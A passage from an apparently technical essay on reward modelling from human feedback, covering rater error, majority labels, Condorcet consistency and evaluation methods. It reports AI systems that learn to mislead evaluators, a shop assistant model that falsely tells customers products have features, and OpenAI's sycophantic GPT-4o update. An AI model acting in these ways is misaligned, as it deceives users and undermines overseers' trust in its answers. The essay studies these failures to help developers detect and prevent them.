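However, there are serious doubts about the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model in training lacked the information to find the answer in 86 to 88% of examples. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was right.

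They repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the source of the reward, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to improve, and the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain the rest.

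Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain on the programming task, where they found that the code had cut off about a third of the prompts. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly ordinary RLHF produces that effect. Their result also suggests a remedy, since the same kind of training improved accuracy once the reward model could compare an answer with its source. Raters who judge a cleaning tip without a list of dangerous mixtures are much like a reward model without the source passage.

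*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant in a simulated shop became much less honest after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant was Llama-3-8b, an open model. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

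The team also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. These estimates changed much less than its claims to customers, so the model seems to have stopped reporting information that it still had. Another language model classified the claims. The setting, a shop where a false "yes" pleases the customer, also encourages false claims especially strongly.

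*RLHS* (2025) tested delayed feedback in the same shopping scenarios. With immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose during training while the actual benefit to customers fell. The benefit rose when the feedback took account of a simulated outcome of the purchase. A developer could apply the idea by showing raters what happened when somebody followed the advice, or what would happen according to a reference book.

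### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

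User feedback was one of several causes in this account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish measurements that separate the causes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

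Each of these ratings came from a single user judging a reply to her own question, so they weren't majority labels. Pooling millions of them removes random error but leaves any preference for agreement that the users share. The users were also in the situation where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, including a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so this one could have had the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had reacted well.

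### What a majority label discards

Suppose two replies to a question are both accurate, and 60% of people prefer reply A. If a reward model trains on single votes for many such pairs, it learns a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for reply A. Majority labels make the preference look stronger:

| Raters behind each label | Labels that favour A | Score lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
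| 9 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

As the panel grows, the preferred reply's lead grows without limit. A reply that 60% of people prefer then becomes indistinguishable from one that 99% prefer, because each wins every majority vote.

If the chatbot gave both replies equally often before training and β is 1, then after training it will give reply A as often as the middle column shows. Xiao, Shi and colleagues argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that when three voters prefer one reply and two prefer the other, a chatbot that always gives the majority's choice ignores the other 40%. They suggest that it should give the two replies 60% and 40% of the time. This is a reasonable goal for questions of taste but not for questions of fact, since a chatbot shouldn't recommend mixing bleach and vinegar 40% of the time just because 40% of raters approved.

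The larger score lead from majority labels helps when raters' errors on a factual question are random, because the right answer should always win, but it makes the harm worse when raters share an error. In the example where 70% of raters preferred the dangerous tips, majorities of five would choose those tips 84% of the time, raising their score lead from 0.85 to 1.64. At β = 1, the chatbot would then recommend the mixture 36% of the time instead of 21%.

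### What Condorcet consistency secures

Majority labels can also correct the fault in the wind farm example, where a reward model trained on all the votes scored reply B highest although A beat both other replies 3–2. False votes caused the fault in that example, but honest votes can cause it too. If three of the five raters honestly rank the replies A, B, C and the other two honestly rank them B, C, A, the vote totals are the same as in the wind farm example.

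A Condorcet winner is a reply that beats every other reply in a head-to-head majority vote, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such a reply first. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward modelling is Condorcet consistent if the developer compares every pair of replies, replaces the votes on each pair with one majority label, and lets the reward model give each reply any score. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by their number of head-to-head wins. In the example, A comes first with two wins, B has one and C has none.

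The property prevents a reply that collects many votes in lopsided comparisons from outscoring the majority's choice, but the majority can still be wrong. If most raters miss the chlorine gas, the dangerous tip can be the Condorcet winner, and the theorem then guarantees it the highest score. The theorem also doesn't determine how far the winner should lead. A Condorcet winner has won all its labels, so raising its score always fits the data better, and its lead grows indefinitely unless the developer penalises large scores. The usual penalty, on the squares of the scores, keeps them finite without changing their order.

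A related theorem covers the common practice of collecting one vote per pair. Reward modelling is Condorcet consistent in that case too, but only relative to the votes the developer collected. If 60% of all potential raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and a different rater judges each pair, A wins both votes only 36% of the time. With a separate panel of five for each pair, A wins both majorities 47% of the time, and with panels of 101, 96% of the time. The guarantee therefore extends reliably to the wider population's choice only if the panels are large or the preferences are strong.

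Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model then gives all three the same score. Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because they use the same learned features for all replies. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, even with majority labels, a reward model that is a weighted sum of features lacks some of the properties they prove for unrestricted scores.

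### Choosing which labels to train on

A developer with five votes on a pair can train on the majority label, on the share of votes for each reply, or on the pair only if the raters were unanimous. Training on a vote share q means minimising

−q × ln P − (1 − q) × ln(1 − P),

where P is the model's predicted probability that the first reply wins. This has the same effect as entering the five votes as separate records and giving each a fifth of the weight.

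The earlier example with misleading items shows how the choices differ. Raters were right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. If the items are pairs of replies with one right answer, a budget of 5,000 votes gives these results:

| Trained on | Pairs in the training set | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels on misleading pairs | Wrong reply's score lead on misleading pairs |
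|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 5,000 | 22% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Shares of five votes | 1,000 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.85 |
| Majorities of five | 1,000 | 17% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Unanimous pairs only | about 507 | 7% | 99% | 4.24 |

Dropping pairs on which the raters disagree gives the most accurate labels overall but the least accurate labels on misleading pairs, because when all five raters agree on a misleading pair, they are nearly always wrong.

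The last column assumes that the reward model can recognise the misleading feature and learn a separate score for it. If it can't, the overall error rate matters more, and dropping split pairs may help because it reduces the misleading pairs from 20% to about 7% of the training set. A developer can test which labels work better by training one reward model on each kind and comparing the models on pairs that experts have judged.

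For questions of taste, vote shares preserve the most information. Single votes on more pairs are a cheap substitute, and they did well in the 2021 fine-tuning study by Chen and colleagues. Keeping only pairs with very high confidence, as HPSv3 does, suits a model meant to recognise clear differences, but gives it few close calls to learn from.

For questions of fact, the developer should train on the probability that the label is right, which can be very different from the vote share. Suppose five independent raters, each right 80% of the time, split 4–1 between two answers that were equally likely beforehand. The majority is right with probability 98.5%, but training on the vote share would give the reward model a target of 80%. If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, the calculated 98.5% is far too high, so the developer needs some expert labels before relying on it.

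### Checking the trained model

The test labels shouldn't come only from the raters whose votes trained the model. In the example with misleading items, a reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes chooses the right reply on every ordinary pair and the wrong one on every misleading pair. It agrees with 96% of the majority labels from a new panel of five, while a reward model that is always right agrees with 83%. A developer who tests on majority labels would therefore discard the better model. Experts who look up the answers would find the first model right on 80% of pairs and the second on 100%.

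A model with high overall accuracy can still fail on a rare kind of item, so the developer should also collect items on which experts overruled the majority and keep them out of training. A hundred such items are enough to measure accuracy on them to within ten percentage points. In the example, experts would have to check about 1,500 random unanimous items to find that many, because only 6.6% of those labels are wrong. If the developer knows which feature misleads raters, experts would need to check only about 120 items with that feature.

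Before the last stage of training, she can use Shapira and colleagues' method to check for the problem. She generates replies that contain the suspected error and replies that correct it, and compares their scores. She can then take the highest-scoring reply from sets of 4, 16 and 64 ordinary replies and ask experts to check those she selected. If the error becomes more common as the sets get larger, stronger training will probably make it more common too. This second check also catches cases where the average scores look safe but a few wrong replies score extremely high.

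After training, raters and experts should judge fresh replies from the old and new models to the same questions, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Wen and colleagues' comparison is a good example to follow, despite the flaws in how they trained their models. If approval rises by ten points and expert-judged correctness by nine, the raters are mostly rewarding real improvement, but if correctness rises by only one point, the new replies may just be more persuasive. Evaluators should separately report the share of wrong replies that raters approve, using only questions that both models got wrong.

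Informal testing is less dependable. OpenAI says it will now give more weight to hands-on testing and may block a release over behaviour such as sycophancy even when user trials look good. Its testers did notice a change in tone, but invented statistics or a subtle bug can fool a developer as easily as a rater. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

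The fresh judgements also show whether the panel is still large enough. In the programming experiment, evaluators' accuracy fell from 68.7% on the original model's programs to 54.3% on the trained model's. If raters erred independently and all programs were equally hard, a majority of five would have been right 82% of the time before training and 58% afterwards, and getting back to 82% would take about 110 raters per program. Giving the raters better tests to run would probably cost less. Gold questions made from the old model's replies would not reveal this decline, so after each round of training the developer should replace some of them with ones made from the new model's replies.
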